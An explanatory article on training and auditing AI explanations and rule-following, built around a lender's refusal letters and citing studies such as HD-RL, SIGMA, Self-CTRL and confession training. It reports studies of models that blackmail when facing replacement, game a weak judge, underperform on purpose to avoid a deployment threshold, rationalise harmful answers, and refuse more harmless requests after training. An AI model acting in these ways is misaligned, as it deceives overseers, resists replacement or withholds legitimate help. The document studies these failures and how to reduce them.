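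1. *Collect the posts.* They took 2,260 posts from Reddit that predate ChatGPT. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 summarised each post and wrote a new one of similar length from the summary. They used 60% of the posts to study people's decisions, 25% to train the explanation model and 15% for the final test, and kept each original in the same group as its AI version.
2. *Write explanations.* Three commercial models wrote two to six hints per post, each starting with "Look for". The hints pointed out features, such as informal phrases, but did not give a verdict. The researchers kept the two most different explanations for each post.
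3. *Record decisions.* Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts, and learned the right answer after each one. They were right 51.3% of the time, close to chance. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts.
4. *Train a simulator.* Five small neural networks learned to predict how likely people were to answer "AI" after reading a given post and explanation. Their input was the internal representation that the Qwen 3.6 model computes when it reads both.
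5. *Train the explanation model.* A copy of Qwen 3.6 wrote eight explanations for each post. The simulator scored them, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The simulator was useful but imprecise. On new posts, its log loss, a measure of prediction error, was 0.57, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess of 50%. A version that saw only the posts scored 0.67, so most of the improvement came from the explanations. Given two explanations of the same post, the simulator picked the one that had led to more correct decisions 64% of the time, with half credit for ties. That rose to 72% when the shares of correct decisions differed by at least 25 percentage points. These comparisons were noisy because each explanation had only about four human decisions.

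#### The logarithmic reward

The reward for an explanation is the natural logarithm of q, the simulator's estimate of the probability that a reader will decide correctly:

r = log q

Suppose the simulator predicts that 70% of readers will decide correctly with explanation A and 55% with explanation B.

- A earns log 0.70 ≈ −0.36.
- B earns log 0.55 ≈ −0.60.

Both rewards are negative because a probability below 1 has a negative logarithm, but training depends only on how they compare. Their average is −0.48. A's reward is 0.12 above the average and B's is 0.12 below, so training makes A more likely and B less likely.

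The logarithm never changes which explanation ranks higher, but it gives more weight to differences among bad explanations. The 15-point gap between A and B is worth 0.24, while the same gap between 25% and 10% is worth 0.92, almost four times as much. Shu and colleagues list this as a limitation because the reward is not quite the accuracy they want to maximise. They did not compare the logarithmic reward with rewarding q directly.

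A penalty also keeps the model's writing close to that of the original Qwen 3.6. A second penalty subtracts 0.001 for each token (a word or part of a word), so B would have to be about 240 tokens shorter than A to make up the difference.

#### Results of the randomised experiment

In the final test, 1,277 people made 14,789 decisions about 678 new posts. Shu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of seven groups. The percentages below are estimates that adjust for differences between participants and between posts.

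| What readers saw | All posts | Human posts | AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post alone | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Explanations from untrained Qwen 3.6 | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| The same model, prompted with examples of helpful and misleading explanations | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
| Explanations trained on people's preferences (RLHF) | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Explanations from a model rewarded for its own correct answers | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
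| Explanations trained on decisions by a language model playing the reader | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| HD-RL explanations | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |

HD-RL's 63.8% is 12.5 points above the 51.3% in the initial data, but the earlier decisions involved different posts and explanations. Within the experiment, where comparisons are fairer, HD-RL readers did 13.6 points better than people who saw only the post and 8.6 points better than the next best group. The website did not offer all seven versions at the same time, so some of the differences between groups could reflect who visited when. The groups also varied in size, from 38 to 350 people.

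People preferred the preference-trained explanations to those from the commercial models in 62.2% of 550 comparisons, but readers who used the preference-trained explanations correctly judged whether a person or an AI wrote a post only 54.0% of the time. This is probably because readers who can't tell who wrote a post also can't tell which explanation is helpful. When one explanation of an AI post pointed towards AI authorship and the other towards a human author, people chose the one pointing to AI only 50.8% of the time. They did tend to favour length, choosing the longer explanation 58.7% of the time when it had over 50 words more.

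Most explanations pointed towards human authorship, regardless of who wrote the post. One AI post described its supposed author as "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. An explanation could present this phrase as informal emotion, which suggests a person, or as a balanced contrast, which suggests an AI. A judge model classified 81.4% of HD-RL's explanations for AI posts as pointing towards AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method. In the initial data, people recognised 65.3% of AI posts when the explanation pointed towards AI and 37.3% when it pointed towards a human.

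Using a language model in place of the volunteers was cheaper but worked less well. People had decided correctly at a rate near chance, but Qwen 3.6 was right 76.4% of the time with the same explanations, probably because it could already recognise AI writing. A simulator trained on its decisions therefore learned little about which hints people need.

#### The second task

Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with short speeches from the US Congress, asking people to judge whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They trained a new simulator on 11,615 decisions by 2,413 people, then tested the explanations on 300 new speeches with 480 people. Readers were right 50.7% of the time with the speech alone, 51.2% with explanations from the untrained model prompted with examples, and 61.7% with explanations from HD-RL. This experiment did not include explanations trained on preferences,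 so the only evidence that HD-RL beats them comes from the first task.

### Where training on decisions can fail

**The reward needs a known right answer.** Shu and colleagues knew who had written each post. A lender has no known right answer for whether an applicant deserved a loan, but it can create one for a narrower decision, whether to challenge a refusal. It could reuse its test of whether readers can contest a refusal, planting errors in only half of the applications. It would give letters higher rewards if they led readers to challenge the refusals of applications with planted errors and accept the rest.

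Whoever defines the right answer controls what the system learns to write. If the lender defined accepting the refusal as the right answer in every case, the same method would produce letters that discourage legitimate challenges.

**The simulator has to stay accurate as the explanations change.** It was trained on reactions to explanations written by the commercial models, and HD-RL then trained a model to write explanations that the simulator scored highly. The simulator predicted that 71.2% of decisions would be correct with HD-RL, but only 63.7% were. Its prediction matched the observed 55.1% for the explanations trained on a language model's decisions, and was too low for the other two trained methods. Shu and colleagues emphasise that its average error across all four methods was only 4.5 points. But the large overestimate was for the one model trained to maximise its scores, which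 suggests that some of HD-RL's gains existed only in the simulator. A developer could reduce this error by regularly collecting human decisions on the new explanations and retraining the simulator on them.

**A hint can convey the model's verdict.** The explanation model wrote its hints without seeing the right answer, so it could choose helpful ones only by recognising who had written the post. The model rewarded for its own correct answers classified 85.6% of new posts correctly. Readers who always followed its verdict would have done far better than HD-RL's readers. Shu and colleagues left verdicts out to avoid anchoring people to the AI's view. Their experiment shows that training can improve hints, but it did not test whether hints help more than a plain verdict.

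**The reward doesn't measure faithfulness.** HD-RL rewards a hint about balanced phrasing if it leads readers to the right answer, even if the model recognised the post by something else. This may be acceptable for a tool that teaches people what to look for, but not for a refusal letter. Suppose a data error caused a refusal, but the letter falsely blamed the applicant's income, which annoyed her so much that she challenged the refusal. The letter would earn a high reward because she made the right decision. The lender should therefore run the postcode swap first and give the decision reward only to letters that pass.

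### Fitting explanations to the reader

Feedback from a mixed group of readers trains explanations for the group as a whole, but a loan officer and a first-time borrower may need different ones. Shu and colleagues collected no demographic information, so their results can't show which readers HD-RL helped most. Such differences can be large. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, obstacles such as a 30-second wait mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people made the best possible replacement 11% of the time with an obstacle and 2% without one. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

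Asking a model to write for a particular audience may not be enough to make its explanations fit that audience. In *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered "why" questions for adults with an elementary, high school or graduate education. Raters who weren't told the intended audience identified it correctly for only about half of the explanations, which covered 400 questions, and they placed most explanations at high school level. For explanations that the researchers had found online themselves, the figure was 79%, though those explanations covered only 40 questions.

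They also asked people at each level of education whether an explanation introduced something new and connected it to what they already knew. By this measure, GPT-4's explanations were informative about 20% less often than explanations from the web. Physics graduates found an informative explanation at their own level for only 19% of the questions. GPT-4 is several generations old and the researchers used a single simple prompt, so current models may well do better.

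Using readability scores as a reward is risky. GPT-4 wrote longer answers with more uncommon words for more educated readers, averaging 8.5 sentences for graduates and 4.6 for people with an elementary education. But on a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length, the scores for the three audiences overlapped heavily, mostly between high school and college level. Joshi and colleagues found that this formula correlated with the raters' judgements, but a model trained on it could raise its score just by splitting sentences, without explaining anything the reader didn't already know.

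The lender could group test readers by what they already know about credit, then train and test its letters separately for each group. It would also have to repeat the faithfulness test for every version. For example, a letter for loan officers might list the applicant's postcode and existing debts, but a model asked to simplify it for applicants might keep only the debts because they are easier to explain.

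## Training a model to apply written rules and report breaches

Applicants' reactions can show the lender which letters people understand, but not what company policy allows. An applicant who doesn't know that the policy forbids using postcodes can't object when a decision breaks that rule. Suppose the lender writes a specification with three rules:

1. Decide on income, debts and repayment history, and never on where the applicant lives.
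2. Put the most influential fact first in the letter, and give no more than four.
3. If information is missing, ask for it before refusing.

Some of the lender's rules restate statutory duties, and the lender chose the rest. The lender has to train the model to apply these rules, then check whether it follows them or only mentions them.

### How rules enter training

The lender could put the whole specification in every prompt, which needs no training. But Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* that a comprehensive policy makes prompts long and slow to process, and that the model can still miss the instruction it needs.

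Earlier training methods used rules mainly for grading. In RLHF, people use the rules to choose between answers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model critiques and compares answers using written principles. Under both methods, the model in training has to infer the rules from the graded answers. For example, it might see thousands of acceptable letters without learning why a letter with five reasons was unacceptable.

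OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) presented a way to teach a model the text of the rules. OpenAI used it for o1 and its other early reasoning models. It works in six steps:

1. *Train a reasoning model to be helpful.* OpenAI left safety data out of this stage.
2. *Generate reasoning with the rules in view.* A program adds the relevant rules to each prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to them, then an answer.
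3. *Filter the results.* A judge model that can see the rules scores each example, and the developers discard the poor ones.
4. *Remove the rules from the prompt.* Only the user's request, the reasoning and the answer remain.
5. *Fine-tune the model on these examples.* The reasoning refers to rules that the prompt no longer contains, so the model has to learn them to reproduce it.
6. *Reinforce.* The model answers further prompts, and a judge model that can see the rules provides the reward.

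Nobody has to write the reasoning or the answers by hand. An example for the lender might contain an application followed by the reasoning "The policy excludes the address, so I will compare the repayments with her income and debts." After training on enough examples, the model should recall the first rule without seeing it.

In an example from OpenAI, a user encoded a request for a way to pay that the police couldn't trace, and told o1 not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, recalled the policy on illegal behaviour and identified the trick, then refused. OpenAI found that o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024, and refused fewer harmless requests.

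### What later studies found

Many developers now use the method to pass safety reasoning from one model to another. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this with seven teacher models and six students. The students learned to reason like their teachers but still gave some unsafe answers. The researchers also sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many of the requests that had received an unsafe answer on the first try received safe ones more than half the time.

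Pathmanathan and Huang found that the trained student's activations were more like the original model's when its answer was unsafe. Choosing the answer with the least similar activations out of eight cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but scores also fell by 8% in maths and 11% in general knowledge. The lender's model could similarly learn to write about policy while still making some decisions as it did before training.

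Larger or more capable teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. The largest student lost about half of its general ability after learning from a very small teacher, roughly a tenth of its size.

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, removed the teacher. They gave Qwen 3.6 a specification and had it write its own training tasks, in pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action. The model also wrote a checklist for each task and graded its own answers. The reward for an answer was:

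R = R_checklist × R_specification

The first factor is the share of checklist items the answer meets, and the second is the share of the specification's sections it complies with. An answer that meets three of four checklist items and complies with seven of eight sections earns a reward of 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66. An answer could therefore earn a fairly high reward while breaking a rule. When selecting examples for supervised fine-tuning, however, Zhang and colleagues accepted only answers that complied with every section.

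In one test, the model acted as an email agent that was about to be replaced and could respond with blackmail, leaks or murder. It behaved unethically in 79.1% of cases before training and 3.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers' own version of deliberative alignment, which used the same specification but simpler training prompts, reduced the rate to 11.6%. Rewarding compliance with the specification alone was less effective and made the model slightly more willing to carry out harmful requests on another test. A general instruction such as "be fair to applicants" apparently needs concrete cases with concrete criteria.

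A version of the specification with only the titles of its principles reduced misbehaviour less than the full text. A version about safety alone reduced it most, but the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. Zhang and colleagues warn that the model reinforces its own reading of the specification, even where that reading is mistaken.

### Training on reasons as well as actions

Anthropic's researchers had already found that models learn more from examples of good behaviour when the examples include good reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) reported that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of test scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%.

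The researchers then generated new transcripts with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to respect established rules. As in deliberative alignment, they deleted the instructions before training. The assistant made the right choice in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often explained the choice in terms of its values. Training on the best version reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The instructions may have changed other qualities of the answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of these explanations.

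A much smaller set of conversations, in which users asked for advice about ethical dilemmas they faced, worked equally well. The most important step in preparing these conversations was showing Claude the relevant part of Anthropic's written principles and having it rewrite each reply. Without that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. The researchers had turned off the hidden chain of thought, so the reasons in this study were the explanations that the user sees.

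These results support the approach of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which mostly explains the reasons for its guidance so that the model can construct suitable rules itself. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution. They worried that a model might learn to recite the text without acting on it, but models that recalled it better also tended to blackmail less. However, what models said Claude believed still differed from what they said they believed themselves.

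In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026), Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions containing the same five rules. One gave no reasons for the rules, one stated that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a rule to favour America. The rules included a preference for six cheeses common in America, a preference the researchers chose because the original model rarely showed it.

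All three models learned to pick the listed cheeses and American companies almost every time. When the researchers asked why, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. The motivation written into the training text changed the models' explanations but not their choices, and it made little difference on tests of honesty, misbehaviour and general ability.

This doesn't directly contradict Kutasov and colleagues, because they compared examples with and without good reasoning, whereas Khursheed and colleagues varied the justification for a fixed set of rules. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that detail matters more than motivation, because a specification with extra sub-rules worked about as well as one that explained its values. But Khursheed and colleagues trained only one small model, once per constitution, so they could have missed modest differences.

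A good reason in the specification can become a stock phrase in the lender's letters. If the specification says the debt limit protects customers from hardship, the model may tell every refused applicant that the lender is protecting them, even those refused because of their postcode.

### Whether a model that cites a rule acted on it

When Zhang and colleagues turned off their fine-tuned model's reasoning, unethical behaviour in the email scenarios rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. The original model's rate rose only from 79.1% to 84.0%. The fine-tuned model's reasoning, which referred to specific sections of the specification, therefore helped reduce its unethical behaviour. The test doesn't show that any particular citation mattered, and even without reasoning, the fine-tuned model's rate was less than half of the original's.

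Khursheed and colleagues showed that the opposite can also happen when they rewarded their models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The models trained on a constitution learned to do this more slowly than the original model, but after 120 training steps they gave harmful answers about as often. The constitution-trained models preceded 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules did not apply, for example because a makeshift blade was "just a small weapon", compared with only 34% for the original model. Reminding the trained models of their constitution didn't restore their refusals.

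Whether a model keeps a stated commitment can also depend on what it believes about its grader. In an experiment from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish a coding task. The researchers used synthetic documents to persuade it either that the grader rewarded finishing by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. A version from late in reinforcement learning broke its promise far more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

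The lender can test rule citations with pairs of cases like those in *SIGMA*. Suppose two applications are identical except that one lacks a payslip. Under the third rule, the model should ask for the missing payslip and decide the complete application. If it refuses both and cites the rule in both letters, the cited rule did not affect the outcome. The lender can also rerun an application with the rule changed in the prompt, although a model that has memorised the old rule may ignore the new one.

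### Comparing a model's priorities with an organisation's

A model can follow every written rule and still weigh facts differently from the organisation that uses it. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measured this from decisions alone. They fitted a statistical model to an organisation's past decisions to estimate how much weight each fact carried, did the same for a language model's decisions on the same cases, and compared the two lists of weights:

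cos θ = (β_org · β_model) / (‖β_org‖ ‖β_model‖)

The numerator multiplies the two weights for each fact and sums the products. The denominator removes the effect of the weights' overall size, so the score runs from −1 for opposite priorities to 1 for identical ones. Suppose the lender's weights for income, debts and postcode are 3, 4 and 0, and its model's are 3, 0 and 4. The score is 9 / (5 × 5), or 0.36. The lender and the model could still agree on most applicants if people with heavy debts tended to live in the same postcodes.

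Weller and Barkett first studied 1,000 rulings by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial. Ten models scored from −0.21 to 0.84 on how closely they matched the Court's priorities, and those with higher scores predicted its rulings more accurately. Describing the Court's weights in the prompt greatly improved some of the lowest scores, raising GPT-5.4-nano's by 0.91.

The same approach largely failed on a German dataset of 1,000 consumer credit decisions. Five models started between −0.25 and 0.06, and none exceeded 0.21 after reading about the organisation's weights. They were 44% to 54% accurate on cases split evenly between good and bad risks, compared with 71.5% for the simple statistical model. They also differed widely in leniency. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks, and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% of the same applicants as good.

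The historical decisions gave noticeable weight to applicants' sex, marital status and whether they were foreign workers. When the prompt included the organisation's weights, the language models relied more on legitimate facts such as the applicant's current account and the length of the loan. They did not rely more on the protected characteristics, and four of the five models gave less weight to foreign-worker status. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models resisted discrimination or couldn't adopt an unfamiliar policy, especially since the models performed poorly on the task.

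The models' statements didn't match their decisions either. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but that fact carried only 15% of its estimated weight without the guidance and 3% with it. An auditor who read only the labels would have greatly overestimated how much the model relied on nationality. The estimates also miss facts that nobody coded and combinations that a weighted sum can't express.

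The study used prompts, but it matters for training because a company's past decisions can conflict with its written policy. If the lender trained its model on old approvals that favoured one side of the river, it would teach the model to do what the first rule forbids. The lender has to decide whether it wants the model to learn its past decisions or its written policy.

### Making stated rules and behaviour agree

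*Self-CTRL*, a June 2026 study from MIT, presents a method for making a model's stated rules and its behaviour match by changing either one. In one example, Llama 3.1 stated that it would not respond to requests that invoked stereotypes or discrimination, but then complied with a request to argue that non-western thinkers should be ignored. Training could make the model refuse that request, or make it state that it sometimes complies with such requests.

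The model answers two separate prompts. One asks how it handles a kind of request, and the other makes a request of that kind. It doesn't see either answer while writing the other. A scoring function then measures how well the stated rule predicts the response. In *explanation training*, the program holds the model's most likely response fixed and rewards the candidate rules that fit it best. In *behaviour training*, it holds the most likely rule fixed and rewards the responses that fit the rule. The researchers combine the two with a weight λ:

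L = λ · L_behaviour + (1 − λ) · L_explanation

With λ at 0, training changes only the stated rules. With λ at 1, it changes only the behaviour.

#### The coin experiment

The researchers first tried explanation training on a task with exact answers. They taught a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with a probability of heads between 10% and 90%. The training data included sequences of flips for every coin but the true bias for only 50 of them. The model learned to produce realistic flips for the other 50 but couldn't state their biases.

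The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a coin with the stated bias would produce the model's own flips. If the model flips seven heads in ten and states a bias of 0.7, the reward is 7 log 0.7 + 3 log 0.3, or about −6.1. If it states 0.5, the reward is about −6.9. Training therefore favours the statement that matches what the model does, and nobody has to supply the true bias.

The researchers trained on 40 of the flips-only coins and kept ten for testing. They used R² to measure how closely the model's stated biases matched its own flips. R² is 1 for a perfect match and negative when the statements are worse than always guessing the average. Training raised R² from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the ten test coins. The test result was about the same as the 0.62 for a model that had learned the true biases of all 90 other coins.

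#### Rules about harmful requests

The researchers then used 756 requests that test a model's safety rules. They asked the model to state what it would refuse, what it would provide and under which conditions. Since no formula can check such a rule against a response, they had the model act as a jury whose members followed different ethical theories. A vague rule tends to divide the jurors, which lowers the rule's score.

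In the main test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash acted as an auditor. For each stated rule, it wrote one request that the model should refuse and one that the model should answer. The researchers also tested the model against attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and measured its refusals of ordinary requests.

| | Before training | Explanation training | Both | Behaviour training |
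|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted refusals that were refused | 36% | 92% | 91% | 62% |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 15.0% | Smaller reduction | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 1% to 3% | 3% | 7% | 10% |

Explanation training made the stated rules much more informative. The model answered nearly all of the requests that the auditor expected it to answer. Behaviour training made the model much safer, but also increased its refusals of harmless requests from one in a hundred to one in ten. People who use the model for ordinary work would probably notice this change, though the researchers call it small.

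Behaviour training also shows that a response can comply with a rule as one judge reads it without making the rule useful to anyone else. In another test, the auditor predicted whether the model would refuse 400 borderline requests, with and without reading its rules. The gain from reading them was:

gain = (accuracy with rules − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the auditor is right 60% of the time without the rules and 92% with them, the gain is 0.8. Explanation training raised the gain from −0.09 to 0.81, but behaviour training left it at −0.29, meaning the rules misled the auditor. The researchers suggest that the rules stayed vague, so Gemini and the Llama jury interpreted them differently. On the auditor's first test, rewarding good responses without showing the judge any stated rule worked slightly better than behaviour training.

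A model's stated rules can also easily match its behaviour without being useful. Without safeguards, models often stated that they followed the principle "be safe" in all situations. A model that claims to refuse everything and does so is also perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore required specific rules and penalised refusals that the stated rule didn't call for. They also found that the training data must include requests on both sides of a rule. Qwen3 complied with so many requests that the data contained little information about when it would refuse. The researchers did not test deliberately deceptive requests, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviour.

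The lender could first use explanation training to find out during testing that its model relies on postcodes, and then use behaviour training to push the model's decisions towards the lender's written policy.

### Self-reports of broken rules

A model trained on rules will still break some of them, and the lender would like to know when it does. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains models to write a second output that reports whether the first one followed its instructions. In this *confession*, the model lists the objectives its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

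The confession has its own reward, which depends only on honesty. If the model cheated on the main task and earned a high reward, it keeps that reward and earns another for admitting what it did. Barak and colleagues compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in without penalty.

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that can fool the judge of its answers has less reason to fool the judge of its confessions, though it presumably could. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick that exploits the tests has a 50% chance. Training then favours the trick. In the confession, a false claim of success might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge. But admitting the trick is easy, because the model can point to the code that does it, and the judge can check that code without examining the whole solution.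 If the judge accepts an honest admission more than half the time, admitting the trick earns a higher reward than lying about it.

OpenAI tested this argument by using the same weak judge for answers and confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its length. As training went on, the judge detected fewer of the word-count errors in the answers. For cases where the model had failed, the judge's accuracy on confessions rose to nearly 100%, because the model increasingly reported the failure.

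In later tests on unfamiliar tasks, training made models more likely to state that specific misbehaviour had caused them to fail an objective. It made little difference when models had behaved well, since even untrained models seldom reported misbehaviour then. Results got worse on one test, in which a model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Trained models often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't state that they had done so to stay below the limit. A confession can therefore report a breach accurately but leave out the reason for it.

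Models were also more likely to miss a breach when they were confused than when they had cheated on purpose. The lender's model can easily check whether its letter lists five reasons, but it may not detect that the postcode decided the case. It would then mistakenly report that it had followed the first rule, so the lender would still need to change the postcode and compare the result with the confession. Barak and colleagues hope that a model's access to its own activations makes its confessions more accurate, but had not yet tested this by having it confess for another model's answers.

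The researchers also note that a confession comes after the breach, so it doesn't prevent it, and that its fixed format can miss problems nobody thought to ask about, which a chain of thought might reveal. A monitor looking for the influence of hints and biases often did worse when it read confessions than when it read the chain of thought, although confessions helped in some cases. But the judge needs no answer key, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training tasks instead of only to special tests of honesty.

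Confession training adjusts the same parameters that the model uses for its main work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting honest reporting in a small add-on that is inactive while the main model answers. Developers can then train the add-on to flag possible problems as readily as they like without changing the answers. Simply prompting a model to report on itself may add little. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model without special training wrote its answer and a structured self-report together, and the report mirrored the answer. If the lender's letter is misleading, a compliance form that the model fills in at the same time might well repeat the error.

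### Executing the rules as code

The lender could also apply the rules with a separate program instead of the model. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) converts a company's policy into logical rules that a program can run. The language model only answers factual questions about a document, and the program determines whether the document complies.

Their example concerns non-disclosure agreements. The company objects to any contract that treats unmarked information as confidential, because staff can't tell what they must protect. The program flags a contract if this formula is true:

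(W and not M) or (O and not C) or X

The language model reads the relevant clause and answers five true-or-false questions, giving supporting text for each: whether the definition covers written information (W), whether written information must carry a confidentiality mark (M), whether the definition covers spoken information (O), whether someone must confirm spoken information in writing (C), and whether the contract expressly waives marking (X). The program reports a breach if O is true and C is false, whatever the other answers are.

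To build such a system, the researchers first have a language model split the policy into separate rules and rewrite each one to cover the underlying problem as well as the policy's exact wording. The express waiver case came from this step. The model then translates the rules into formulas and questions. The researchers test each rule on a passage that should break it, and if the system misses the breach, another model repairs the formula or question.

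Malik and colleagues compared PolicyGuard with ordinary prompting, using GPT-4.1 for both. They checked five real contracts against 95 company guidelines, which required 475 decisions. PolicyGuard was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 75.8% for a direct prompt. Always answering "compliant" would have been right 86.5% of the time, so a better measure is F1, which combines the share of reported breaches that are real with the share of real breaches found. PolicyGuard's F1 score was 73.7, and the best prompt's was 42.9. The prompts raised far too many false alarms.

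PolicyGuard was also more consistent than a direct prompt when the review was repeated. The direct prompt was right 76.1% of the time on a single run, but it got only 69.1% of the decisions right on all ten runs. PolicyGuard fell only from 93.4% to 92.1%. About half of its advantage in accuracy came from clearer rules, since adding the rewritten rule to the direct prompt raised accuracy to 84.4%. A company that isn't ready to write code can therefore still improve accuracy considerably by writing clearer rules.

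The evidence comes from one company. The prompted models that PolicyGuard outperformed had not been trained on the policy, so the study doesn't show that code works better than a model trained by deliberative alignment. PolicyGuard also missed a third of the breaches in one contract, although that contract had only five. It checks each rule separately and doesn't keep track of people and obligations across the whole document.

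| | Rules trained into the model | Rules executed as code |
|---|---|---|
| Case that nobody foresaw | The model may apply the purpose of the rule | The program applies only the conditions someone wrote |
| Same case twice | Decisions can differ | Same decision if the extracted facts are the same |
| Changing a rule | Retrain and test the model again | Edit and retest the rule |
| Source of the explanation | The model's own account, which needs checking | The rule that fired and the facts it used |
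| Typical failure | The model cites a rule and breaks it | The model misreads a fact, or the rule is badly written |

Code is the better choice when a rule depends on facts that people can define in advance and the same facts must always lead to the same result. Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose debt payments would exceed 40% of their income. The applicant who earns £28,000 a year earns about £2,333 a month, so her limit is £933. If the model finds monthly payments of £1,000 in her documents, the program refuses the loan, and the letter can state her income, her payments and the limit. She can then check the arithmetic and correct any wrong figure. However, the rule may still refuse someone who could have repaid, even when it is applied correctly.

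Training is better for rules that call for judgement, such as whether a career break explains a gap in someone's income. If the lender listed the acceptable explanations, applicants would soon bring one that wasn't on the list. The lender can combine the two methods by having the model assess the career break and a program apply the debt limit. The letter should then make clear which part was a judgement, because the lender has to test that part by changing the facts and rerunning the model.

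The explanation is more reliable only if the program makes the decision. If the lender only uses code to check finished letters, the checks can confirm that each letter gives no more than four reasons, but the model may still be refusing people because of their postcodes.

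## Deciding how to revise an explanation when someone objects

Once the lender starts sending its letters, some applicants will dispute them. The lender's reviewers will reject some letters too, and so may a regulator. Applicants often have a legal right to contest a refusal, but that right doesn't settle whether the lender should change the wording of the letter, the decision, the model or a rule in its specification.

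### Five kinds of objection

| Objection | Example | What should change | Who can approve the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact is wrong | "I earn £36,000, not £28,000" | The record, then the decision and letter if a rerun gives a different result | A case reviewer who has checked the evidence |
| A reason is missing | "You refused me because of where I live" | The letter, if a rerun confirms it, and the model and decision if the policy forbids that reason | The testing team for the letter, the model's owner for retraining, a case reviewer for the decision |
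| The text is unclear | "What does 'affordability' mean?" | Only the wording | Whoever edits the letters |
| The rule is disputed | "Your debt limit is unfair to people with short loans" | Possibly the rule, for everyone | The lender's credit committee, or a court or regulator with power over it |
| The person dislikes the outcome | "This is ridiculous, I need the money" | Nothing | Nobody needs to, but a reviewer should check the case |

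A justified objection doesn't always change the outcome. Correcting the applicant's income to £36,000 wouldn't get her the loan, but correcting a mistyped postcode could. If it did, her objection to a factual error would also have revealed that the model relies on postcodes, which the explanation had left out.

When an applicant disputes a rule, the credit committee should decide whether to change it. If the rule changes, the lender should reopen the other refusals that depended on it. If a reviewer quietly made an exception instead, the lender would be treating that applicant better than people with the same debts who didn't complain.

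A lender can easily put an angry message in the last category too soon, because false statements in its letter can keep the applicant from finding the real error. The lender should ask her which statement she thinks is wrong and rerun her application regardless of her answer.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) sorts challenges by whether they concern the truth of a claim, its evidence, the model's competence, its agreement with established knowledge, its right to give advice, or the harm its advice could do. These categories help researchers study how models react, but they don't determine what to change in an explanation, since "That's baseless" could refer to a wrong fact or a missing reason.

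### When feedback contradicts an earlier rule

Belief revision, a branch of logic, studies how to add information that contradicts a set of beliefs while giving up as little of the set as possible. Rago and Martinez (2024), in *Advancing Interactive Explainable AI via Belief Change Theory*, apply it to explanations of classifiers. They represent what people know about a classifier as a set of rules. Some rules record the classifier's decision in an individual case, and others describe a general pattern. A user's feedback is another rule. Two rules conflict if they cover the same case but have no decision in common.

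When a user's feedback conflicts with existing rules, the system's stage determines which takes precedence. During development, the feedback does. When a group of people is evaluating the system, either the feedback or the rules can change. After deployment to many users, the existing rules take precedence, so a lender, for example, would accept only the part of the feedback that fits them.

Suppose the lender's explanations include the rule "refuse if income is under £30,000", and a loan officer replies with "approve if the applicant has no debts". The rules conflict for applicants who earn under £30,000 and have no debts.

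| Stage | Earlier rule after revision | New rule after revision | Someone with £28,000 and no debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Refuse if income is under £30,000 and there are debts | Approve if there are no debts | Approve |
| Evaluation (one possible compromise) | Refuse if income is under £25,000, or under £30,000 with debts | Approve if there are no debts and income is at least £25,000 | Approve |
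| Deployment | Refuse if income is under £30,000 | Approve if there are no debts and income is at least £30,000 | Refuse |

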